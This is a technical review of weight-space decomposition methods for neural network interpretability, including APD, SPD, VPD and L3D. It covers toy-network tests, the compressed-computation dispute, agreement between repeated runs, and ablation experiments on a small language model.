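Braun and colleagues expected one mechanism per feature, spread over several neurons. For every neuron and feature, they multiplied how strongly the feature affects the neuron by how strongly the neuron affects the matching output. They compared these products in the target model with those in the best-matching component. APD started with 130 components because some always drop out of use during training. It found a component for each of the 100 features, and each component used the same neurons as the target model does for that feature, although somewhat more weakly.

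The researchers also tested the components by ablation, running the network 10,000 times with feature 42 set to 1 and a random half of the components removed each time. The output changed a great deal when the component for feature 42 was among those removed, and hardly changed otherwise. On ordinary inputs the separation was less clean, because some components also did part of the computation for a second feature.

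APD selects an average of k components per input across each batch, and the choice of k caused much of this trouble. At k = 1.28, APD spread some features over several components. At k = 1, more components each handled two features completely. Both problems nearly disappeared when Braun and colleagues forced the components to have rank one in each layer, and SPD later used a similar constraint.

Bushnaq and colleagues used SPD to find the same 100 pieces in the matrix that leads into the neurons, with a closer match. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* reports that some of these pieces can be found without the rest. With only features 5, 10 and 15 as target data, the targeted method recovered exactly the three corresponding pieces in about 500 training steps, compared with about 2,500 for the full set.

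SPD and APD decompose the matrix that leads out of the neurons differently. APD split it into about 100 components, one per feature. SPD split it into 50 pieces that are active together, which Bushnaq and colleagues read as a single component of rank 50. They believe APD's answer was wrong because k was poorly chosen. But they also write that they were originally unsure which of the two answers was right, so SPD's result for this matrix helped them decide what the answer should be instead of recovering a known one.

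The researchers had some reasons to prefer SPD's decomposition to APD's besides the fact that SPD produced it. SPD's pieces showed less shrinkage, and they did not carry out part of the computation for a second feature. Setting SPD's penalty on importance too high also made it produce a decomposition like APD's, with roughly one piece per feature, but the importances then fell far below 1 and the output errors rose. A researcher could notice those errors without knowing the right decomposition.

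### The dispute over what this network computes

A network computes in superposition if it uses the sparsity of its inputs to compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Braun and colleagues were not sure that their network did this, so they used the term "compressed computation" to avoid claiming it. The main evidence that it did was its low loss. If a network computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the other 50, the average loss on each ignored feature would be 1/6, because half of the feature's values are negative and require no output from the neurons. The average loss over all features would then be 1/12, or about 0.0833, whereas the trained network reached about 0.06.

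Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to the path that bypasses the neurons. Let the columns of a matrix E be the 100 random directions. Writing the features into the large vector and reading them back gives EᵀEx, which is not quite x, because random directions are not exactly perpendicular. The neurons have to make up the difference, so their real target is

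ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE.

The entries of M off the diagonal are typically about 0.03 in size.

With M set to zero, the network no longer beat a loss of 0.0833 on sparse inputs. A network trained with M returned to that loss as soon as training continued without M. With random matrices for M, the loss fell as the entries grew to about 0.03 and rose beyond that. The neurons' read and write directions also lay mostly in a 50-dimensional subspace determined by M. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that the network does better by fitting M, and that it is probably not an example of computation in superposition.

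Some of the evidence fits this account less well. Unlike the 50-function solution, the trained network responds to all 100 features about equally and uses several neurons for each. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain how the trained network works. Weights they constructed from M alone beat 0.0833 but did not match the trained network. They also did not work out how well the 50-function solution would do if adjusted for M, so 0.0833 is not an entirely fair baseline for the task with M. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that comparing losses requires checking the mechanism too.

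Heimersheim, who worked on both earlier papers, then helped make the task work as its designers had intended. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the bypass, so that M is zero, and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily, including those from ignoring a feature completely. The network still learned half the features and ignored the rest under squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well under the fourth power.

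They could also explain how this network works. Each feature switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 such sets. When they moved the values produced by one feature onto another feature's neurons, the largest output was always the other feature's. Given the sets, a description with three numbers came within about 13% of the trained network's loss, whereas the 50-function solution had about 28 times that loss. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) accepts both findings, so the disagreement now seems largely settled. The original network's advantage comes mostly from M, while the same task with a different loss does produce computation in superposition.

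The dispute affects our account of what the pieces do more than where APD and SPD divided the original network. The 100 features enter along 100 independent directions, and most inputs contain only a few of them. Splitting the matrix by feature is therefore sparse whatever the neurons compute, provided the matrix reads every feature. So the 100 pieces are not evidence that the network computes 100 ReLU functions, and describing each piece as computing one of them overstates what it does, since it partly serves to fit M. Bhagat and colleagues discovered the role of M by rewriting the training task, without using a decomposition.

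Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim intend to test APD and SPD on the new network. It should be a better test, because its mechanism was found by reverse engineering rather than assumed from the task. When a single positive feature is present, only five to seven neurons are active, so splitting the matrix leading out of the neurons into one piece per neuron would use at most seven pieces for that input. This split should score better on minimality than a rank-50 block that is always in use.

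### Mechanisms spread across layers

Braun and colleagues tested whether a component can extend over several layers by dividing the 50 neurons between two successive layers and keeping the task the same. APD, now with 200 components, again found components that each served one feature and used the right neurons in both layers. The decomposition had more errors than with one layer, and more components served two features.

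Bushnaq and colleagues used SPD to decompose this network and a three-layer network with 51 neurons and 102 features, which was too deep for APD. The matrices leading into the neurons split by feature, and the matrices leading out formed one component of rank 50 or 51 across all the layers. But the results for these deeper networks depended on the random start. In the two-layer network, the pieces also used the neurons slightly too strongly, and the researchers did not understand why. They grouped the pieces across layers themselves, which was easy because they knew which feature each piece should serve.

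In all these networks, the expected mechanisms come from an argument about what training should have produced. Braun and colleagues also built one network by hand, so its mechanisms are known. It approximates four wave-shaped functions of one input, x, using ten separate neurons for each function, typically spread over two layers. Four other inputs switch the functions on and off, and the output is the sum of those that are on. Because all four functions depend on x, splitting the weights by input feature would not separate them.

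APD did worst on this network. Small changes in the settings led to very different results, and the researchers describe the published decomposition as "cherry-picked" from many runs. Its four components mostly correspond to the four functions, but some weights ended up in the wrong component, and some components contain weights that the original network lacks. Braun and colleagues suspect that a hand-built network is harder for APD than a trained one, or that the simplicity penalty discourages a component from having weights in a layer of its own. Either could be true, but the result is still a reason for caution, because the correct decomposition is more certain for this network than for any of the others. Bushnaq and colleagues did not test SPD on it.

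### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, also look for mechanisms in weight space but do not split the weights themselves. Their method, L3D, runs the target model on one input and on a second, randomly chosen input, whose output serves as a reference. It then computes the gradient, with respect to all the weights, of the distance between the two outputs. This gradient shows which small weight changes would move the first output towards the reference or away from it.

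L3D learns a set of low-rank directions in weight space from which it can rebuild these gradients. It calculates an amount along every direction for each gradient, keeps the largest 10% of these amounts across the batch and sets the rest to zero before rebuilding the gradients. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt gradients. The directions need not add up to the original weights, and their length and sign are arbitrary, so L3D gives up parameter faithfulness. It can show which changes to the weights affect the network's output for a given input, but not how much of the existing weights belongs to each mechanism.

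On the five-feature model of superposition, L3D's directions were almost exactly parallel to the columns of W, although 19% of the gradients remained unexplained. A second network had five hidden units and computed ten different weighted sums of its ten inputs. L3D found one direction per input with an error of 6.4%. The weights calculated from these directions matched the true weights with an r² of 0.92.

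A third test used 30 input features in six groups of five, where the features in each group were always active or inactive together. The expected answer was six mechanisms of rank five. L3D had eight directions available and used six, one for each group. But rank-one directions explained the gradients almost as well as rank-five directions. The test therefore shows that L3D can identify which features belong together, but not that it can determine the rank of each group's mechanism.

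The hardest network had four hidden layers and squared each of five inputs. L3D found one direction for each input, but the error was 32%. Chrisman and colleagues blame much of this error on the fixed 10% limit, which, with five directions, allowed only half a direction per input on average. Changing the weights along one direction mostly affected its corresponding output. Larger changes began to affect other outputs too, as one would expect from a method that relies on gradients.

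### A two-step circuit in a small transformer

The expected answer is harder to state for networks with attention, because a mechanism may involve several positions in a text. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs Smith trained a transformer with two single-head attention layers on 64-token sequences. In each sequence, a special token appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed it the first time.

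The expected circuit has two steps. In the first layer, the token to be copied attends to the special token just before it and records that it follows a special token. In the second layer, the special token at the end attends to the token with that record and copies its identity.

Of the 100 subcomponents available for each matrix, SPD used one in each of the first layer's query, key and value matrices, and one in each of the second layer's query and key matrices. These subcomponents were important mainly at the positions where the two steps need them. In the second layer's value matrix, SPD used 11 subcomponents, of which about five were important at a time. Christensen and Riggs Smith attribute this to the amount of information the matrix has to pass on, since a single number can hardly identify one token out of 128. The grouping step has to determine how many mechanisms the 11 subcomponents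 make up.

A further test supported this account of the first step, in which a token finds its predecessor by position. Removing positional information from the later token's query reduced its attention to the special token from 1.0 to 0.09. When the weakest pieces were removed one by one, SPD also needed fewer pieces than singular value decomposition to match the output.

The evidence is weaker for the first layer than for the second. When only the important pieces were kept, the model's output was almost unchanged. The attention pattern diverged by only 0.002 in the second layer, but by 0.385 in the first. The first-layer divergence may come from positions that don't affect the answer, since the training loss counted only the last token, but the researchers don't break it down by position. They also acknowledge that the true mechanisms of even a toy transformer are difficult to establish,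 and that their evidence comes largely from ablations.

### Settings chosen with the answer in view

Tuning is a problem for any test with a known answer, because researchers can keep adjusting the settings until they get the expected result. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that APD often needed extensive tuning to find the correct solution. The table compares their choices of k with the average number of features, or functions switched on, per input.

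| Network | Average number present | k | Simplicity coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Compressed computation, one layer | 1 | 1.28 | 10 |
| Hand-built functions | 0.2 | 0.22 | 5 |

In three of the four networks, k is within 30% of a number the researchers knew only because they designed the data. For compressed computation, they explain that they chose 1.28 so that a batch would almost never contain more features than selected components. Nobody could choose k this way for a language model. The simplicity coefficient also varies by a factor of almost 30. Braun and colleagues did not test all these differences systematically, but they report that the loss coefficients significantly affect the result.

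This objection applies less to SPD, which has no k. Even so, Bushnaq and colleagues judged the importance penalty "just right" for compressed computation when it gave one piece per feature in one matrix and 50 pieces in the other. Too low a penalty would be hard to notice, because the output errors stay small and the only sign is that each feature uses many pieces. In an unfamiliar network, the features might really work that way.

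The toy results also rest on a weaker test of mechanistic faithfulness than the definition requires. Bushnaq and colleagues note in the VPD paper that no earlier application of SPD had measured how much adversarial ablation changes the output. This omission probably matters less for a network with a hundred pieces than for a language model with thousands, where random masks are a weaker test.

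## Evidence from repeated runs and added capacity

Nobody knows a language model's mechanisms in advance, so researchers cannot check a decomposition against the right answer, but they can check whether repeated runs agree. If the criteria fix a single decomposition and training finds it, two runs from different random starts should produce the same pieces, apart from harmless changes of order, sign and scale. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this kind of agreement a prerequisite for recovering any true units, because if two runs conflict, at most one of them can have found the only correct answer.

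Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because two runs can agree for the wrong reason. Archetypal sparse autoencoders, for example, had seemed unusually stable from run to run. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced this stability to the fact that every run began with the same dictionary, so the runs agreed perfectly before training started.

### Scoring the agreement

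The usual score is the mean maximum cosine similarity. For each piece aᵢ in run A, one finds the most similar piece bⱼ in run B, and then averages over the n pieces of A:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ).

Perpendicular vectors have a cosine of 0. The order of the pieces makes no difference, and neither does their length.

For a weight matrix, one strings the entries into a single vector and proceeds in the same way. The dot product of two rank-one matrices UVᵀ and U'V'ᵀ is then (U·U')(V·V'), and the length of UVᵀ is the length of U times the length of V. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

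cos(UVᵀ, U'V'ᵀ) = cos(U, U') · cos(V, V').

Two pieces whose writing directions and reading directions each have a similarity of 0.7 therefore have a similarity of only 0.49 as matrices. Reversing the signs of both U and V changes neither the piece nor the product.

Two runs can both be correct and still get a low score. When inputs fill a plane, for example, one run may split the identity matrix along the axes and another along directions rotated by 45 degrees. Both splits are correct, but they score 0.71 for both the writing and reading directions and 0.5 for the pieces. The scores fall further as the rank rises, and for an identity matrix of rank 50 and a random rotation, they are about 0.35 for the directions and 0.13 for the pieces.

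### Two runs of VPD on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues compared repeated runs of VPD on their language model, which has 67 million weights. As baselines, they also repeated runs of ordinary transcoders, which each replace one layer, and cross-layer transcoders, whose units can write to several layers at once. They trained some transcoders end to end, to reproduce the model's final predictions, and others locally, to reproduce each layer's output.

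| Objects compared across runs | Mean maximum cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD writing directions (U) | 0.48 |
| VPD reading directions (V) | 0.52 |
| VPD rank-one pieces (UVᵀ) | 0.28 |
| VPD pieces grouped into components | 0.32 |
| Transcoders, trained end to end | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained end to end | 0.35 |
| Transcoders, trained locally | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained locally | 0.61 |
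| Untrained VPD writing directions | 0.13 |
| Untrained VPD reading directions | 0.13 |
| Untrained VPD rank-one pieces | 0.01 |

The untrained baselines measure how much agreement arises by chance. They differ because a rank-one piece has many more entries than a single direction, and random vectors with more entries are closer to perpendicular. The baselines also rule out the fault that Brzozowski and Chung found, since these runs had almost nothing in common at the start.

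Training therefore made the runs more similar, raising the average similarity for whole pieces from 0.01 to 0.28. But a similarity of 0.28 corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees, which is far from a match. The same average could arise if every piece had a poor counterpart, or if about 27% of the pieces matched perfectly and the rest matched no better than chance. In the second case, a researcher could trust the pieces that recur and set the others aside, so the distribution matters as much as the mean.

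The transcoder scores are for single directions, so they should be compared with VPD's single-direction scores of 0.48 and 0.52, not with the rank-one score. VPD's scores are slightly higher than those of transcoders trained end to end, as VPD is, and well below the 0.81 of ordinary transcoders trained locally.

Local training probably helps because it requires a transcoder to reproduce a layer's output even in directions that later layers ignore. A transcoder trained end to end can output anything in those directions. Bushnaq and colleagues do not regard the extra requirement as a clear advantage, because some of a layer's output has no effect on the predictions, and they would rather leave out this noise than reproduce it. VPD's error on the hidden activations is still fairly close to what it is when they train it to reduce that error directly (0.41 against 0.33).

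Local training may also favour units that are easy to find. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google. In a dictionary of 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in another run, and about 7,600 of those aligned with a single neuron of the original layer. Most recurring features were therefore copies of neurons, which the layer's nonlinearity already distinguishes from other directions. In a dictionary of a million features, the number that recurred rose only to 22,000, and slightly under half of those were copies of neurons. Nobody has reported the same analysis for the transcoders in the table, but the Gemma result is a reason not to read their 0.81 as evidence that they found 81% of the true mechanisms.

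Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much the scores matter. Neural networks may be easy to train because many different settings of the weights work well, and the researchers think there may similarly be "an entire space of optimal parameter components" that are all mechanistically faithful. They would like runs to agree, other things being equal, but consider mechanistic faithfulness more important.

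The numbers are consistent with that view but do not establish it. The view requires the decompositions to be equally good as well as different, and a similarity score does not measure quality. If the view is correct, a statement based on a single run, such as "this piece closes brackets", would belong to one of many possible descriptions of the network, and a second run might divide the same computation among other pieces.

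### Agreement on two prompts

Runs agree much better when they cover less of a model's behavior. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* decomposed the same language model twice for only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The reading directions were highly similar across the two random starts, and the writing directions agreed well except in the query and key matrices of the attention layers. The comparison was fairly strict because it matched pieces by their whole matrices and then compared the two directions, U and V, within each pair, instead of allowing a different partner for each direction.

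The exception may arise because a query affects the network only through its dot products with keys, so any part of a query piece's writing direction that is perpendicular to every key in use can vary freely. Query and key pieces can also rotate together without changing their dot products. Adversarial masks should prevent this, because they test the learned query pieces against the original key matrix and the learned key pieces against the original query matrix, but the paper attributes the lower agreement to some remaining drift.

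Another check varied the prompts instead of the random start. If the pieces are real, decomposing the network for both prompts together should give roughly the union of the pieces found for each prompt alone. The joint decomposition had 77 pieces, and 69 of them strongly matched a piece in at least one of the single-prompt decompositions.

| Where the joint decomposition's pieces had a match | Number |
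|---|---|
| Only in the "numpy" decomposition | 18 |
| Only in the "pandas" decomposition | 19 |
| In both | 32 |
| In neither | 8 |

This is better evidence than a repeat on identical data, because adding a prompt could have rearranged all the pieces. The 69 strong matches are very unlikely to be due to chance, since untrained pieces have a similarity of about 0.01.

Still, two prompts are an easy test. In this model, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. The prompts have three tokens each and share the first, so they give each matrix at most five different activations. Five vectors in a space of 768 or more dimensions are almost certain to be independent, which is the favourable case in the mathematics because each input can have its own piece. Ordinary text contains far more features than the model has dimensions, which is when exact ties between decompositions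 arise. The search for two prompts is also smaller, with about three pieces per matrix instead of several hundred.

The agreement may also come partly from coarser units, since a narrow target can merge pieces that the full VPD decomposition keeps separate. Two runs can agree on a merged piece without showing how it should be divided. The training settings also differed, including the predictor of importance and the final exponent of the sparsity penalty, so the narrow target may not explain all of the improvement. Testing progressively broader targets with the same settings would show where agreement starts to fall.

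### Giving the method more pieces

A decomposition can also change when the researcher allows it more pieces, as happens in feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues tested for this by running VPD with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the 38,912 subcomponents of their main decomposition, a range of about 19,500 to 156,000. They counted a subcomponent as in use if it was active at least once in a million tokens.

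The count stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 at all four sizes, while sparsity and reconstruction quality hardly changed. Transcoders used nearly all their units at both 4,000 and 32,000. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern for VPD or SPD on every other model they decomposed, including toy networks and a smaller language model trained on simple stories.

Mechanistic faithfulness predicts this result, because needlessly specialised pieces would spoil the output whenever a test run switched the unimportant ones back on.

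Even the smallest run had nearly three times as many subcomponents available as it used, so the experiment shows that VPD leaves extra subcomponents unused, but not what happens when there are too few. More importantly, decompositions can have the same number of pieces and still consist of different pieces. The three tied decompositions for inputs at 120 degrees, for example, have two pieces each. VPD's runs are consistent in how many pieces they use but not in which ones. Locally trained transcoders are nearly the opposite, finding similar units when a run is repeated but using more units whenever the dictionary grows.

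Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the units directly. For each unit in a small run, they counted the units in a larger run whose writing directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with its own. More than one match suggests that the larger run has split the unit. This happened to 57.0% of the units in a 4,000-unit transcoder when compared with a 32,000-unit one, but to only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest VPD run when compared with the largest.

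The contrast is not decisive, because many of VPD's pieces may have had no match at all and so could not have had several. VPD's writing directions had a mean maximum similarity of 0.48 across repeated runs, just under the threshold for a match. The relevant measure of splitting is the share of pieces with several matches among those with at least one, but the comparison does not report how many pieces had at least one.

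| VPD pieces with at least one match | Share of these with several |
|---|---|
| 5% | 54% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 25% | 11% |
| 50% | 5% |

For the transcoder, the corresponding share is at least 57%, since at most 100% of its units can have a match. VPD's share would be close to that only if about 5% of its pieces had any match in the larger run.

That is unlikely but possible. Bushnaq and colleagues report qualitatively the same results for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7. If runs of different sizes match about as well as runs of the same size, an average of 0.48 requires at least 26% of the pieces to have a match above 0.3. If multiple matches remain rare at that threshold, most of the pieces that have a counterpart have only one. The low figure therefore probably reflects some real resistance to splitting, but comparing 2.7% with 57.0% exaggerates the difference, and the flat count is stronger evidence.

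A more direct test would check whether several pieces in the large run add up to one piece in the small run. It would also catch splits that the similarity threshold misses. For example, if a piece splits into four parts that share its reading direction and have mutually perpendicular writing directions of equal length, each part has a similarity of exactly 0.5 with the original, so none counts as a match.

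### Why runs disagree

Repeated runs can produce different decompositions because training failed to reach the best one, because several are equally good, or because the network contains interchangeable mechanisms. Better training would remove the differences only in the first case.

Sparse autoencoders give some idea of how much each cause might matter, because researchers have repeated far more runs of them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in a large autoencoder for the language model Llama 3 8B recurred across random starts. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise reports that often fewer than half of the features recur, and that frequent features are more stable than rare ones.

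Insufficient training partly explains why repeated runs find different features. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders on a small language model and looked at the features that recurred either in both other runs or in neither. After 50 million tokens of training, 15% of these features recurred in both, and after a billion tokens 76% did, so stopping early would have made most features seem arbitrary.

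However, more training did not remove all the disagreement between runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The share of unstable features fell early in training, then levelled off and was still about 8% after ten billion tokens.

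Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that many of the unstable features form different bases of the same subspace. To test whether this could happen, they built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 80 in general directions and 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly in every run. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs recovered something close to the plane.

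In GPT-2, the directions spanned by one run's unstable features also described other runs' unstable features well. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the unstable features spread over roughly 60% of the activation space's dimensions, and any random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a random vector's squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

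The stability of features also depends on the training objective. In Gerasimov and colleagues' setting, 0.3% of features were unstable when the autoencoder was trained with a penalty on the size of the activations, compared with about 10% when it kept the 64 largest activations. But the penalised version explained less of the variation in GPT-2's activations (83%, against 89%). Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the autoencoder's weights, which raised the mean maximum cosine similarity from at most 0.32 to about 0.7. The penalty also eliminated some 90% of the features in the version they examined most closely, and they suspect that a smaller dictionary would have had much the same effect. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports more consistent dictionaries from a different sparse-coding method. Changing the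 objective or the method can therefore increase agreement between runs, but this does not show that the resulting features are the network's own units.

Agreement between runs still helps show whether there is anything to find. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, they found almost no stable features. Automatically written explanations of the features could still score well, so a good score doesn't show that a feature would reappear in a second run.

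VPD has had no comparable study, but similar experiments could separate the causes. The easiest is to train the same runs for longer. If the similarity of 0.28 keeps rising, unfinished training is at least part of the explanation. Researchers could also slightly perturb one run's final pieces and start a new run from them. If the new run returns to the original pieces, and a run started from different pieces reaches the same loss without moving toward them, the objective probably has several equally good solutions. Researchers would need to compare each term of the loss separately, because the penalty on Δ makes up almost the whole total and could hide a difference in sparsity.

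Even equal losses would not show why the pieces differ between runs. One test is to add up the pieces marked as important for a given input in each run, weighted by their importance, and compare the resulting matrices across runs. If the sums agree but the pieces do not, the runs differ only in the bases they use for higher-rank mechanisms, and grouping the pieces should remove the disagreement. Bushnaq and colleagues' grouping raised the score only from 0.28 to 0.32, which suggests that different bases are not the main cause. Comparing the sums would give a clearer answer, because they do not depend on the grouping, which was untuned and partly random.

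The sums can also differ between runs. For three input directions at 120 degrees, one run may give v₁ its own piece while another uses the whole identity matrix for it. The sums for v₁ are then different matrices, although both return v₁ correctly. In this example, common inputs should have more stable pieces than rare ones, because the rarest direction is the best one to leave without a piece. Researchers could check this by plotting each piece's similarity across runs against how often the model uses it. In an online discussion of the VPD paper by Bushnaq and colleagues, a commenter expected particular trouble with circuits in the same layer that are all used on every token, or whose use is perfectly correlated. In those cases, no input reveals the boundary between the circuits.

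It would also help to compare when pieces are in use, as well as their weights. Lim and colleagues did this for sparse autoencoders and found that the activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while a feature's second-best match showed almost no correlation. If two VPD pieces had different weights but were important on the same tokens, they would more likely be versions of one mechanism than two unrelated ones.

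Redundancy in the network needs a different test. When either of two mechanisms is enough to produce an output, the random start may decide which one a run marks as important. Each run then finds one real mechanism and misses the other. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* looks for such cases by removing the same piece from the full model and, separately, from a reduced model that contains only the important pieces. If a hidden substitute exists, the removal does little harm in the full model and much more in the reduced one.

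The researchers first tried this test on a small transformer trained to copy a number. During training, they randomly switched off one of its two attention layers, so each layer had to learn the task by itself. The test revealed many duplicate pieces that the decomposition had missed. On language models, the researchers found no sign of missing duplicates in a decomposition for the "numpy" and "pandas" prompts, but some preliminary signs in one for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The test works only for the small fraction of pieces whose removal barely harms the full model.

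Pooling the pieces from several runs could help show why the runs disagree. If the disagreement comes from redundancy, pieces that appear in only some runs should be substitutes for one another, and the pool should stop growing once it contains all of them. If it comes from a free choice of basis, every new run will add new pieces without covering any more of the network's computation.

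## Evidence from removing and editing components

Decompositions from different runs could disagree and still both describe the network well, so disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong. Removing and editing components tests a single decomposition more directly. If a component does one job, removing it should impair that job and little else, and changing its output should change the network's output predictably.

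### The decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues ran the most extensive tests of this kind on their four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allotted, 9,972 were in use at the end of training. The model needs an average of 205 of these per token, or about 2%. The second layer has 848 subcomponents in use and needs 19 per token, while the fourth has 3,472 and needs 92.

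Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether a token needs the remaining pieces by measuring the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token. They also compared each loss with the original model's losses during training. If a set of masks recovers 12% of the training compute, its loss matches the one the original model had reached after 12% of its training. Every row below except the first leaves out the catch-all component Δ.

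| Masks | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.71 | 6.7% | 100% |
| All pieces kept whole | 2.72 | 6.6% | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 5.8% | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 5.3% | 12% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 5.0% | 9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 4.9% | 8% |

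Even a rise of 0.23 in loss undoes most of the model's progress, because a model improves slowly late in training. Random masks leave the unimportant pieces at half strength on average, and the model predicts better this way than with those pieces removed, so together they probably contribute something useful to its predictions. Part of the difference may also come from VPD's training, which rewards good predictions under random masks but never directly tests the removal of all unimportant pieces at once.

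Adversarial ablation does far more damage. The next table gives the KL divergence from the original model's predictions after an optimiser has adjusted the masks for different numbers of steps.

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8. After 20 steps the masked model still generates somewhat coherent text, but after 160 steps it does worse than uniform guessing. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore matter a great deal.

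### Six pieces or 150

A single prediction can depend on fewer pieces than a whole text does. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. To find the pieces behind this word, Bushnaq and colleagues held the pieces fixed and learned new importances for this one prediction, with a penalty for each piece kept.

Using the importances directly as masks, so that a piece with importance 0 is absent, leaves six pieces. Four of them form a path that carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost", through the neurons of the first layer and the attention of the fourth. The other two, in the third layer, respond to the verb "lost" and make object pronouns more likely. Together, the six pieces look like a complete small mechanism. Removing the last piece of the gender path from the full model changes its top prediction to "his", and the same six pieces also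 predict "her" after "The lady lost".

Bushnaq and colleagues then required the prediction to hold under random and adversarial masks as well, and 150 pieces remained. They tested both sets of pieces with all three kinds of mask and recorded the probability of "her".

| Pieces kept | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

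A set of 14 pieces, which they selected using random masks alone, also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks.

Under the milder masks, both sets give "her" a higher probability than the full model does. This can happen because the researchers optimised for the word "her" rather than for matching the model's own probability of 0.586. The full model also contains pieces that favour other words and pieces that counteract those. With both kinds removed, little raises the probability of other words. Adversarial masks can restore the pieces that favour other words without the pieces that counteract them, and the six-piece set contains nothing to offset their effect.

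Part of the difference in size comes from the penalty on each piece, which was about eleven times as high for the six-piece set as for the 150-piece set. But a second case suggests that the masks matter more than the penalty. The model can also predict the closing bracket after "u" and "v" in angle brackets. With equal penalties, 14 pieces were enough for this prediction under simple masks, while adversarial masks required 162 for the closely related prediction right after "u".

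The bracket prompt is also the best evidence that the stricter test is a better guide to the full model. Removing the relevant output pieces of the second layer's attention from the full model reduces the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model relies on them. In the reduced model that Bushnaq and colleagues obtained with adversarial pruning, removing the same pieces leaves the probability at about 1 under simple masks but lowers it to 0.021 under adversarial masks. A researcher who used only simple masks would have concluded that the bracket prediction does not need these pieces.

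A set of pieces can be enough to produce an output without showing where the mechanism behind it begins and ends. In the pronoun case, a set of six pieces and a set of 150 are both enough under simple masks. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem affects much of the earlier research that looks for small subnetworks by masking out the rest of the network.

The larger set also fails to show clearly where the mechanism ends. Some of its pieces may help produce "her", while others may only suppress competing predictions that appear under certain masks. Adversarial pruning left 150 pieces for the princess prompt and 160 for "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his". The two sets share 95 pieces at the same positions, so much of the princess set has nothing to do with her gender. The set is also incomplete, since a search of only four steps still lowers the probability of "her"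 from 0.586 to 0.443.

### Pieces that are almost always in use

Removal can also show that a mechanism spans several parts of the architecture. In the model's second layer, several attention heads attend mostly to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece, each spread over several heads. The query piece is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%. This was the only query piece in the layer whose removal greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, so the behaviour belongs to the pair of pieces more than to any single head.

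The criteria leave some freedom in pieces like these, however. Let every input to an identity matrix have the form (1, t), where t is usually 0 but sometimes takes various other values. The pieces (1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ and (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ add up to the identity. The piece that reads the first coordinate is always in use, and the piece that reads t is in use only when t is not 0. Exactly the same holds, apart from one isolated value of t, for

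(1, 0)(1, 5)ᵀ and (−5, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ,

and the 5 could be any number. Minimality and the frequency penalty cannot tell these pairs apart. But removing the piece that is always in use leaves (0, t) in one case and (−5t, t) in the other. What such a removal does to the rarer inputs therefore depends partly on an arbitrary number, and two equally good runs could give different answers.

### How much robustness to demand

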